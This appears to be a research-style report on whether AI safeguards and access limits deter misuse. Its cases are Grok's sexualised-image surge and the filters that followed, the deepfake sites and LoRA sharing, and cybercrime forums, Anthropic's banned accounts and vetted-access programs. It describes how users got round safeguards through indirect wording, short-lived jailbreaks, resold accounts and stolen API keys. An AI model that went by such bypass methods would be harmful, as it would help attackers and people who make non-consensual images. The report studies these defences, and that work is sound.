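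Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public, although some attempts may have gone undetected. A relay network can easily resell a model that anyone in a supported country can buy, but it would have to pass a much stricter check to obtain one reserved for selected customers. Restricting a model to selected customers may therefore keep it out of a country more effectively than a regional block.

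### A programmer's detour and a company's purchase

An Italian programmer who wanted ChatGPT back had to spend some time finding a way around the block, but could then work much as before. The effort was small and came mostly at the start, so a modest barrier such as an employer's rule against VPNs could be enough to stop someone. A Chinese laboratory can buy the skill it lacks from a relay network, so its access to Claude depends mainly on its willingness to keep paying for as long as it needs answers.

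Organisations are also easier to detect than individuals, though harder to discourage. Anthropic says it recognises distillation by its volume and repetition, such as tens of thousands of similar requests across hundreds of accounts. A single programmer connecting through another country looks like any other customer there.

Someone seeking help with a weapon could be as determined as a laboratory and as inconspicuous as a programmer. They might need only a few hundred exchanges, fewer than the average fraudulent account handled in Anthropic's February figures, so a system that looks for unusual volume would probably miss them. They could also buy access from the same kind of relay network, since these networks serve small customers too, including scientists in blocked regions and a Chinese studio that used Claude to pose as thousands of invented people on its dating apps. A regional block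 mostly means that these customers have to pay a reseller, so a developer that wants to withhold dangerous help from them has to recognise the request itself.

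## AI-made sexual images of real people: Grok's limits and the closure of MrDeepFakes

In January 2026 X, the social network formerly called Twitter, tried to make its chatbot Grok refuse requests to undress people in photographs. Users had flooded Grok, which was built by X's owner xAI, with these requests. Eight months earlier MrDeepFakes, a website for fake sexual videos of celebrities, had closed permanently. Both cases concern non-consensual intimate images, meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Someone with no technical ability can now make one from a single photograph, or ask a stranger to do it, so a barrier has to stop people who lack skill but may be very determined.

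### Three changes to Grok in under three weeks

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) says that making and sharing a sexual AI image of a real person used to take four steps. The user had to find a tool, get a photograph of the person, generate the image in private and post it somewhere. On X, a user could reply to someone's photograph with a request, and Grok's account would post the altered picture in the same thread, where the person in it could see it. X then made editing even easier, and later restricted it twice.

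| Date | What X changed | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| December 29, 2025 | Added one-click image editing | Free editing of other people's photographs, up to a daily limit |
| January 9, 2026 | Limited image requests to Grok's account to paying subscribers | Undressing people, for subscribers; free image generation in the Grok app and on its website |
| January 14–15, 2026 | Blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, and geoblocked such images on X in places where they are illegal | Leotards and one-piece swimsuits on X; sexual images in the app and on the website |

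The payment limit added friction, and the later block removed the capability, but only from X. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian point out in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) that one model can have several interfaces, so closing one leaves the others open. After the payment limit, journalists found that people could still edit images for free in the app, on Grok's website and through other parts of X.

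The surge began on December 31, when Elon Musk, who controls xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between that day and January 8, or about 490,000 a day, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, or about 35,000 a day. It reports that the payment limit cut the number significantly, but gives no daily figure afterward.

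AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit that investigates online platforms, found that verified users, most of whom pay X, made 22% of Grok's images before the limit and nearly all of them afterwards. If these users had continued at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the number of images would have fallen by 78%. The real drop was smaller if people subscribed to keep using Grok, and larger if subscribers lost interest as the craze passed.

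The share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from around half of those AI Forensics sampled from late December to below 10% by January 13–14. The payment limit can't easily explain this drop, unless subscribers wanted very different pictures from everyone else. X probably started filtering requests a little before it announced the block. Without a comparison group, it is also hard to say how much of the drop came from people losing interest.

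A large share of the activity may have become private. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* reports that Grok's app and website would produce images far more explicit than those from its account on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. Another analysis from mid-January, which Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews, found that most of the user-generated Grok content it examined showed nudity or sexual activity. Moving this activity off X spares some victims the humiliation of seeing the picture under their own post, but the person who made it can still send it to the victim's friends or employer.

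IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* summarises a later WIRED investigation, in which researchers said that Grok's filters seemed to have reduced "undressing" of real people. Some users complained on Reddit and deepfake forums about the tighter rules. Others got round the filters by describing what they wanted indirectly, which takes some persistence but little technical knowledge.

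### Why 65% and 3% cannot be subtracted

The best-known estimate of the surge comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X from December 29 to January 8. Software and human reviewers classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. From this sample, CCDH estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children.

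Fontana and colleagues studied the weeks from February 19 to March 27, after both restrictions. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok and could analyse 50,041 in which it had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as fulfilled requests for intimate images of a real person. A human reviewer checked them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. The share falls to 2.94% without the 57 conversations in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture and so may have consented.

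Estimates of abuse during the surge differ widely depending on what each researcher counted, so the figures don't show that the restrictions reduced it from 65% of images to 3%.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | January 1–7 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | December 25 – January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
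| CCDH | December 29 – January 8 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | Early January | Sexualised images | 85% |
| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 – March 27 | Conversations in which Grok fulfilled an explicit request for an intimate image of a real person | 3% |

The first four rows cover roughly the same fortnight, but the highest figure is twice the lowest. CCDH's definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would cover Musk's picture of himself, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request to sexualise a real person. The 53% comes from AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), and TechSpot, a technology news site, reported Oh's 85%.

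The two studies also treated consent differently. CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the requests, so it could not tell whether the person in a picture had asked for it. Fontana and colleagues inferred whose picture it was from the wording of the request, counting "put her in" as someone else's and "put me in" as the user's own. The wording is a reasonable guide but not proof, as they acknowledge.

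The samples differ in ways that could have raised or lowered the 3%. CCDH counted images during a craze, when many people used Grok mainly to make bikini pictures. Fontana and colleagues counted conversations weeks later, when only subscribers could make images through Grok's account. They also had to leave out 1,436 conversations whose pictures had disappeared, some perhaps because X had deleted them as abusive. If all of these had been cases, the share would have been about 5.8%.

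Their software may have missed others. It caught about 98% of the real cases in a check of 200 conversations, but it had already flagged half of that sample. If just 1% of the 47,398 conversations it passed as harmless were real cases, there would be about 470 more, and the share would rise to 4%.

The analysis also leaves out refusals, because it included a conversation only if Grok produced an image. Someone who asked five times and got nothing would not appear. We therefore cannot work out from the 3% how often Grok refused, which is what we would most like to know about a filter.

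AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10%. This is better evidence that the restrictions worked, because the same group measured the same thing both times. If the total number of images also fell by 78%, the number showing people in minimal attire would have dropped by about 96%. That figure covers only Grok's account on X, and part of the drop may be due to fading interest.

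The block was incomplete. Fontana and colleagues found cases throughout the five weeks, and on some days the share exceeded 4%. Of the fulfilled requests, 60% made clothing more revealing and 54% changed it to a sexualised outfit such as a bunny suit, but only 5% asked for a bikini or other swimwear. Bikinis had been the typical request during the craze, and X had named them in its announcement. The filter may have caught the obvious wording but missed other ways to get a similar result, though we can't be sure without data from before January.

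### The subscribers who carried on

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, or 4.2% of the people who had asked Grok for an image. Presumably all of them were subscribers. They asked in public, from accounts linked to a payment, so neither the price nor the risk of being identified had deterred them.

Of the 839 users, 170 appeared more than once and accounted for 56% of cases. The nine most active accounted for 20%. The true concentration is probably higher, because the researchers saw only a sample of Grok's conversations. Someone who made ten such images might have appeared in the sample once and looked like an occasional user.

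Banning the nine accounts would have prevented at most a fifth of the observed cases, and fewer if their owners had opened new accounts. Banning everyone after a first offence would have prevented more, since 687 of the 1,526 cases were repeat offences within the sample. Each new account would also need a new subscription, so the friction would increase with use, whereas a monthly fee is the same for one image as for a hundred.

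### From r/deepfakes to MrDeepFakes

In 2017, journalists drew attention to r/deepfakes, a Reddit community whose members used software to put celebrities' faces on performers' bodies in pornographic videos. It had more than 90,000 subscribers when Reddit banned it in February 2018. MrDeepFakes opened within a week, and Ding and colleagues report that many members moved there.

Besides replacing the old community, the new site hosted finished videos, had forums where experienced users helped beginners, and became a market for paid commissions. DeepFaceLab, a popular face-swapping program, directed its users there for technical support. By 2023 the site held 43,000 videos of about 3,800 people.

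The groups that moved from Reddit to Voat or to their own websites generally became less active. MrDeepFakes instead grew, possibly because the technology was new and hard to use, so people had a reason to seek out a specialist forum. Reddit's ban deprived the community of casual visitors who came across it while browsing, but we don't know whether the community would have grown faster without the ban.

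MrDeepFakes closed on May 5, 2025. Its operators said that a critical service provider had withdrawn permanently and that they had lost data. Kiwi Farms had recovered from losing several providers, but MrDeepFakes did not return. Lost data is harder to replace than a provider, and the site's operators also had a new reason to stop, because on April 28 the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. Nobody has confirmed that the vote led the provider to withdraw.

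### Activity on three other sites

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined whether the vote and the closure together reduced activity elsewhere. They followed the anonymous forum 4chan and two large sites for sexual material, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending visitors there. Their data cover November 2024 to the end of September 2025, including 23 weeks after the vote.

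They used a method called synthetic control, which is related to difference-in-differences. Instead of choosing one comparison group, it combines several in whatever proportions best match the affected group before the event. Suppose that weekly posts in a site's deepfake section had always been close to

0.7 × posts in section X + 0.3 × posts in section Y,

where X and Y contain ordinary pornography. The same formula, applied to the weeks after the event, estimates how many deepfake posts there would have been without it. Anything above or below that estimate is the apparent effect.

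| Section | Extra posts per week | As a share of the section's average weekly posts | Extra newly active contributors per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | About half | +111 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | About a ninth | +11 |
| 4chan, Adult Requests | +3,294 | About a third | Unknown, as users are anonymous |

The third column is calculated from each section's total posts over the study. A newly active contributor is someone who had not posted for two months. Website B also has sections for "fakes" and "celebrities", where the estimates were +17 and −65 posts a week, neither distinguishable from chance.

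To test whether their results could be due to chance, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for each comparison section as if it had been the affected one. The deepfake section on Website A diverged from its estimate more sharply than any of the 26 others, and the AI-generated section on Website B more sharply than 50 others. The 4chan result is weaker because they had only nine usable comparisons. With ten sections in total, the affected section would have a one in ten chance of ranking first by luck.

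The researchers read the opening posts of 1,000 threads on 4chan's Adult Requests board, because not every thread there asks for a fake. They classed 86% as requests for AI-made or otherwise faked sexual images, often of people described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

These results are good evidence that the vote and the closure did not cause a general decline, but much weaker evidence that either event caused the increase, although Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro sometimes describe the increase as an effect. On Website A, posting began to diverge from the estimate in mid-March, weeks before the vote. Users may have been anticipating the law, or reacting to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required sites to assess their risks from illegal content by March 16. When the researchers moved the starting date to March 16, the estimated increase was about the same.

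An incident took all of 4chan offline from April 14 to 25. The outage ended three days before the vote, so the board was recovering when the effect was supposed to begin. The comparison boards were also offline, but they may have recovered at a different speed. Users on Website B choose their own tags, so some of the growth in "AI-generated" could reflect people avoiding the tags "fakes" and "celebrities" after the law passed.

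Better software is another possible cause. Image and video generators were improving quickly in 2025, which would increase posting in AI sections but have little effect on sections for ordinary pornography. Synthetic control can't correct for an influence that affects only the section under study.

The increase on Website A also looks too large to have come only from people who used to post on MrDeepFakes. An extra 111 contributors a week over 23 weeks adds up to about 2,560, although this can count someone twice if they stopped for two months and came back. Only 1,880 people ever contributed to MrDeepFakes. They made 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, while Website A gained 737 posts a week. Some of the much larger number of people who only watched on MrDeepFakes may have started posting elsewhere, but nobody tracked individuals between sites, so we can't tell how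 many did.

### What the Take It Down Act had changed by then

President Trump signed the Act on May 19, 2025. Its criminal penalties applied first, while platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up a system for removing reported images within 48 hours. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's data end almost eight months before that deadline, so their study tests whether the threat of prosecution deterred people, not whether compulsory takedowns work.

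Takedown requests may have little effect on the three sites. Website A offers no way to request a removal, and its registration and hosting records point to Belize. 4chan accepts requests, but its threads disappear within days, often before anyone could process one. Website B seems more cooperative and keeps a list of more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it will not host.

The threat of prosecution had affected where some people shared these images. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments from threads about the images on another 4chan board between June and November 2025. Some users said they shared images through Session, an encrypted messaging app, because they believed the law did not cover it. When one asked whether anyone had been arrested, another replied that nobody had. These discussions can't show how many people stopped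 because of the law, since anyone it had scared off completely would not have been commenting.

Most American laws on the subject target individuals. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws and found that only five explicitly applied to technology companies. Minnesota went further in May 2026 and banned websites and apps from letting users undress people in images. If the state can enforce the ban against foreign operators, people who can't run such a tool themselves would lose access to it.

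### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Another removal affected the tools people use to make the images. Civitai is a website where users share AI image models and LoRAs, which are small add-on files that adjust a general model to produce a particular style or person. Someone can train a LoRA on as few as 20 photographs. In April 2025 Civitai announced a ban on models that depict real people, and it removed them in May.

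Users had time to save copies, and 404 Media found that they had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, a larger model-sharing site. The following year Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected links to models that 4chan users had shared. Of the 1,451 sexual models they could still download, nearly all were on one archive site, and 63% had been deleted from their original host at least once. Hundreds of deleted models therefore remained available to anyone who knew where to look. The 63% doesn't measure what share of deleted models survived, because the researchers counted only working links and so missed any model that had disappeared completely.

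The ban still caused some inconvenience. In July 2025 a 4chan user complained that people now had to make private LoRAs of celebrities, and that LoRAs of two women could not be found. Medeiros and colleagues saw mentions of models and other resources rise on 4chan in July and August, and suggest that sharing had moved there from Civitai. The rise came about two months after the ban, which makes that connection uncertain.

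MrDeepFakes lost its data, but when a host deletes a popular LoRA, copies may remain on thousands of computers. Those copies don't help someone who wants a model of a person nobody has targeted before. To make one, they need photographs and either the skill to train a LoRA or newer software that works from one picture. Civitai's ban therefore probably did more to slow the spread of new models than to withdraw existing ones.

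### People who fill others' requests

Many people who want these images never use a model themselves. Cui and colleagues spent 41 days in early 2026 studying 4chan's Adult Requests board, which Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had also followed. A typical requester posts an ordinary photograph of someone and describes the picture they want. Another user, known on the board as a "wizard", makes it and posts it in reply.

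The researchers identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people. Non-celebrities were the targets in 55.8%. The equivalent figure in an earlier study was 4.7%, but that study covered MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrities, so the difference partly reflects the site's rules. The requests are better evidence of what people want, and about 75% of them were for non-celebrities. (The software that recognised celebrities was right 88% of the time in tests, so both figures for 4chan are approximate.)

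Nearly 23% of the 16,876 requests received a matching image in the same thread. This may be an underestimate, because the researchers' software matched faces and would miss a reply in which the face was unclear. A requester who is ignored can also try again. If each attempt independently had a 23% chance, someone who asked five times would succeed with a probability of

1 − 0.77⁵ ≈ 0.73.

Real attempts are not independent, because producers who ignored a photograph once may ignore it again. Even so, a determined person with no skill has a reasonable chance of getting an image without paying.

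Cui and colleagues argue that a small core of producers sustains the board. They found 61 named users who had each posted at least five items and who together posted 4,981, or 21% of the total. The most prolific posted 780, and requests increased when that person opened a new thread. The other 79% came from anonymous users and from named users who posted less. Nobody knows how many people they are. They could be thousands of occasional producers or a few dozen prolific ones who didn't use a name.

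Some of the named producers did more than meet existing demand. Several started threads with rules about whom they would accept, and some asked for the target's name and relationship to the requester. Others used their free work to advertise paid commissions on private messaging apps. Seventeen of the 61 also gave technical advice, which helps other people become producers.

The producers mostly used open-weight models. Stable Diffusion and its successor SDXL accounted for 42% of the fully generated images, and Wan, a video model, for 67% of the videos. A stricter filter on Grok would not affect producers who run these models at home, or their customers, who need only a photograph and an internet connection. The producers do the technical work for them, much as Kiwi Farms' operators did for its members.

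Going through an intermediary still involves some friction. The requester has to find the board, wait, risk being ignored, and show a stranger whom they are targeting. During the craze on X, anyone who saw a photograph could have it altered within moments. People who acted on impulse on X would probably not go to the trouble of making a request on a board, though none of these studies followed users from X to 4chan.

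### Skilled users on 4chan, unskilled users on Reddit

Medeiros and colleagues compared the 4chan threads with 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities devoted to sexual AI content. They describe 4chan's users as more technically sophisticated. One popular model for undressing people came up 1,049 times on 4chan and 18 times on Reddit. About three quarters of 4chan users' requests for resources were for tools to make images independently, such as LoRAs and models.

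Reddit users who discussed undressing tools were mostly interested in commercial apps, which need only a photograph and a few cents. The researchers found 54 such apps, and two thirds of the users who mentioned one also posted a referral link, usually to earn free credits. This evidence compares online communities rather than individuals. Nobody tested the users' skills, and a skilled person might still use an app because it is quicker.

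The two groups depend on different suppliers. In October 2025 the app that Reddit users mentioned most changed its terms so it could cancel rewards and remove credits from accounts. Mentions then fell sharply, and most of the later ones were complaints about lost credits. Some users switched to competing apps. A company can cut off its customers like this at any time, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

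The 4chan users in Medeiros and colleagues' study seemed much less willing to fill requests. Of 17,702 requests for an image, 62 (0.4%) received one, compared with nearly 23% in Cui and colleagues' study. The boards have different purposes, and the studies' methods differ even more. Medeiros and colleagues used software to classify the text of direct replies and didn't look at the pictures, so they would miss an image posted elsewhere in the thread or without a recognisable comment. The true rate was probably higher than 0.4%, but it may still have been low enough to make learning a better option than waiting.

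Some people did learn to make images. Of the 172 named users who posted images, 71 had at first only chatted or made requests. Before posting their first image, 40 of those 71 had exchanged messages with someone who taught others. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that stopping the teachers might be more effective than removing individual pictures. That is plausible, but they don't report how many users who never made an image had also talked to a teacher. If the proportion was similar, the lessons may have made little difference, and these 40 people might have learned from the guides linked at the top of every thread.

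## AI and cybercrime: refusals, account bans and vetted access

Most cybercriminals depend on tools that other people make, much as the Reddit users who wanted fake sexual images depended on commercial apps. They buy a service such as DDoS-for-hire or copy a script from a forum. An AI model could remove that dependence by writing malicious software for a beginner or guiding them through a computer break-in. Developers try to prevent this with refusals, filters and account bans. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also began offering vetted security professionals access with fewer refusals.

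The evidence on whether these measures work comes mainly from two groups. Researchers at three British universities read cybercrime forum posts about AI and concluded that safeguards hold beginners back. Anthropic examined accounts it had banned and concluded that even unsophisticated attackers can now carry out sophisticated attacks.

### What forum members say about AI

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on an archive of more than 100 million forum and chat posts. The researchers, two of whom (Collier and Thomas) also worked on the booter study, searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (getting a model to write software from plain-language instructions). They found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 10, 2025. They read 3,203 of these closely: 300 chosen at random, 300 spread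 across topics, and 2,603 that an AI model had flagged as relevant to vibe coding.

The AI-picked threads were longer and more detailed, but on their own they would have made vibe coding look much more common than it was. The model labelled 106 threads as accounts of AI helping someone overcome a barrier, but when the researchers read the threads, they found that its specific labels were almost always wrong. They therefore based their conclusions on reading the threads rather than counting them, and they give no figure for how many people gave up after a refusal.

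### Beginners and short-lived jailbreaks

Forum members had some early success with jailbreaks for ChatGPT and similar models. From late 2024, they complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Hughes and colleagues later read another 575 threads from a collection that ran to July 10, 2026. By then, the jailbreaks had become more elaborate, and members were still preoccupied with finding them.

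A jailbreak that stops working after a week is a bigger problem for a business than for someone with a single request. A person selling access to a jailbroken model would need about 50 replacements a year. If each took three hours to find (an invented figure), that would be 150 hours of work, while someone who wants one piece of malware needs only one jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues similarly argue that even safeguards people can get around fairly easily may take enough time and trouble to bypass that nobody can build a large operation on top of them.

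The usual fallback was an open-weight model running on the user's own computer. Its developer can't change it after the download, so a jailbreak keeps working. But forum members found that these models were slower and much less useful than commercial ones and took a lot of computing power to run. Many also reported that DeepSeek had lighter safeguards than the American models, which would have given people another reason to switch instead of giving up.

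Products sold as "Dark AI" were also a disappointment. Sellers advertised these chatbots, including WormGPT, which was among the best known, as unrestricted and often as specially trained for crime. Forum members asked for free access and speculated about what the products might do, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used them to learn or to build working tools. In spring 2024, people who claimed to have developed one such product admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot. They had built it on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model, and said anyone could get the same or better results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak.

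Working jailbreaks were not yet scarce, so ChatGPT's safeguards can't explain why this product failed. Its model refused nothing but was of little use to customers because it wasn't very capable.

It is harder to tell how far safeguards explain beginners' lack of success with the better models. Beginners also struggled when a model complied, because they couldn't tell which part of its code was broken. Ready-made scripts were easier to use, and many newcomers wanted to learn from other people and belong to a community. Hughes and colleagues call their evidence that safeguards add friction for beginners "compelling". The complaints support that claim, but they are not evidence that crime fell. Even if the models of 2023 to 2025 had refused nothing, many of these beginners might still have produced very little.

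### Requests that need no jailbreak

Skilled users gained more from AI, mostly by breaking their projects into ordinary programming tasks. No safeguard would stop a request for help with a web form or an error message. One forum member had tried ten scripts for downloading and listing emails before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Other members warned that users need to understand code well enough to spot the model's mistakes.

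Even for skilled users, the gains were modest. AI mostly replaced searching for error messages and copying code from websites, and users spent some of the time they saved checking its output. In early 2026, large numbers of forum members began using Claude for coding, but still mainly for general programming. Many announced they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

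Hughes and colleagues found the clearest effects in spam and low-level fraud. People used AI to fill websites with text that would earn advertising revenue, to run fake social media accounts and to write messages for romance scams. Each request looks innocent on its own, so a developer that refused them would also have to refuse a lot of ordinary writing. Account monitoring works better against this kind of misuse because it can detect patterns across many requests.

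### Accounts for sale, and prices as a measure

Forum members also trade in access. Some resell premium accounts to people who have reached their usage limits, and others offer to help banned users return. Since January 2026, more of these sellers have taken money for Claude access they don't supply. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold discounted "Claude", secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their login details. Fraudulent sellers like these also add friction, much as the police's fake booters do.

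Hughes and colleagues suggest using illicit prices to measure how well safeguards work. They have in mind services that make sexual images of real people, one of which charged $1 for a picture and $40 for 50 in 2023. If any public chatbot would make such pictures for nothing, few people would pay. As safeguards tighten, the price should rise, since

price = computing cost + work of getting past safeguards + compensation for risk + profit.

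The other parts of the price change too, which makes the effect of safeguards hard to isolate. In an invented example, the price of an illicit picture falls from $1.00 to $0.90 over a year, while cheaper computing cuts the price of a lawful AI picture from $0.40 to $0.10. Difference-in-differences gives (0.90 − 1.00) − (0.10 − 0.40) = +0.20, so getting past the safeguards has become 20 cents more expensive, although the fall in the illicit price alone would suggest that they had weakened. The number of pictures sold also matters, because a few cents would deter hardly anyone set on humiliating a particular person.

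The price of a resold account can fall even as access becomes harder to keep. If a developer gets better at finding these accounts, buyers will expect each one to stop working sooner and will pay less for it. A monthly account that costs $20 but lasts only a week is worth about $5. A researcher would therefore have to track the price of a day's working access rather than the price of an account. Hughes and colleagues propose the idea but don't provide a series of prices.

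### The accounts Anthropic banned

Anthropic has much better information about what misusers do with its own models. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only the banned accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to classify. They scored each account's risk out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's apparent intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model and its surrounding software could contribute, and up to 30 for actual or potential damage.

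The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Users may have been more dangerous in the second period, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed to the rise. The models also improved during the year. Because the score includes what the model can contribute, this could raise an account's score even if its owner was no more skilled or malicious than before.

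Users' requests to Claude are more informative than the score. Most wanted help preparing an attack, and 560 of the 832 used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, but those accounts had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. In the second half of the year, more users sought help with tasks that follow a break-in, such as listing the accounts on a network. Guru and colleagues say that some of these users had low or middling skills.

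They also found that a user's skill only weakly predicted the rest of their account's score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08). However, Claude graded each user's skill from their requests and use of tools, and if those grades were often wrong, the true relationship would be stronger.

The median account had used Claude for 16 attack techniques, so many of these people got a lot of help before Anthropic banned them. Guru and colleagues don't report how many came back with a new account. Their figures therefore describe people whom safeguards didn't stop at first, and can't be used to estimate how many people a refusal or a ban discouraged.

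### Small groups and stolen access

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic argues that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". One of its cases is a French-speaking hacktivist who worked alone against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, in some cases through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. They also built a search engine that used stolen data to let anyone look up people linked to a political movement.

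In another case, a group in China that included two computing undergraduates used Claude to look for security flaws in network equipment. In one month it produced more than a dozen possible flaws that nobody had reported before. Anthropic also found people it suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective, who gave Claude general goals and let it work out how to reach them. They may very often not have understood the systems they were stealing from.

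"Sophisticated" can refer to skill or to resources, and these cases are better evidence about resources than about skill. A hacktivist working alone may still be an expert. One of the two students had interned at one security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. AI seems to have let a few people do what used to take a team. The ShinyHunters case is the best evidence that it can also replace expertise. All of these people were determined, and some kept their operations going for weeks.

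Several of them used other people's access to Claude. Customers who use Claude in their own software get an API key, a code that identifies their account. Thieves find these keys in published software or steal them from companies they have broken into. The hacktivist used stolen keys for a month, and one ShinyHunters operator used a victim's key for about three weeks. Identity checks don't stop these thieves because the account belongs to a genuine customer. If Anthropic shuts off a stolen key, the customer has to replace it, while the thief can switch to another stolen key.

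Keeping a model from the public worked better in one case. A Russian-speaking criminal group wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days with similar techniques. The group had already stolen keys from one AI company, but it tried more than a dozen ways to reach the unreleased model and all of them failed. Anthropic could know only about the attempts it detected, and another group might succeed.

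### Comparing forum talk with detected accounts

The researchers and Anthropic studied different people, chosen in different ways.

| | Hughes and colleagues | Guru and colleagues | Anthropic's September cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who they observed | Members of forums that anyone can join | Users whom Anthropic had caught and banned | A few groups and individuals whom Anthropic had caught |
| Period | November 2022 to December 2025, with a smaller sample to July 2026 | March 2025 to March 2026 | December 2025 to August 2026 |
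| How they chose them | Threads that mentioned AI | Accounts with enough detail to classify | The most notable and novel cases |
| Whom they probably missed | People who keep their successes private | People who gave up, or whom Anthropic never noticed | Typical misusers |

The difference in period explains only part of the disagreement, because models improved quickly and most of the forum threads date from before 2026. In the first half of 2026, Hughes and colleagues still found beginners complaining that they couldn't get anything useful out of AI, while Anthropic was banning people who had used it to break into dozens of organisations.

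The other two differences matter more. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new security flaw, but Anthropic found at least two groups that had done so. Both findings can be correct, since someone who has found a valuable flaw has little reason to announce it on an open forum. Suppose that 1% of the people who try AI for hacking succeed. A researcher who reads 300 of their stories at random will find about three successes, while a company that publishes its most notable cases will describe only successes.

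Hughes and colleagues expect that any large gain would have shown up on the forums anyway, because earlier innovations in cybercrime led people to sell tools and guides. That argument is weaker for AI, because people don't need to buy a special tool if an ordinary subscription will do the job. When forum members asked for software that could browse websites automatically, others generally told them to use the mainstream AI products, which could already do much of this.

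The two sides also have different incentives. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies benefit from presenting small experiments as a major threat, and Anthropic sells security products. The forum researchers openly criticize the AI industry, which adds credibility to their finding that its safeguards work.

Most likely, safeguards obstruct many beginners, most of whom would have done limited damage, while a few determined groups get serious help despite them. Nobody has measured how the total harm divides between these groups, so we can't tell how much harm the safeguards prevent.

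### Vetted access for defenders

Refusals are especially awkward in cybersecurity because defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. A company may hire a penetration tester, for example, to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* separates requests that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, from those that also have defensive uses, such as exploiting a flaw. Filters block both by default, but security professionals can apply for access to the second kind. OpenAI launched a similar scheme, now called Daybreak, in February 2026 and announced it in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*.

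The current terms come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company updated on October 6, 2026, and from OpenAI's help page on Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Identity check; decision usually within two days |
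| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits | 75 users; two-week review, now taking longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing critical systems such as power grids | 25 users; review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Defensive work with fewer refusals | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol keep their standard safeguards |
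| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced testing, with specialised cyber models | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier. Individual applicants must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The company generally keeps records of what approved users do, with exceptions for some organisations.

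OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives some idea of how much the tiers differ. The company tested how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
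| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

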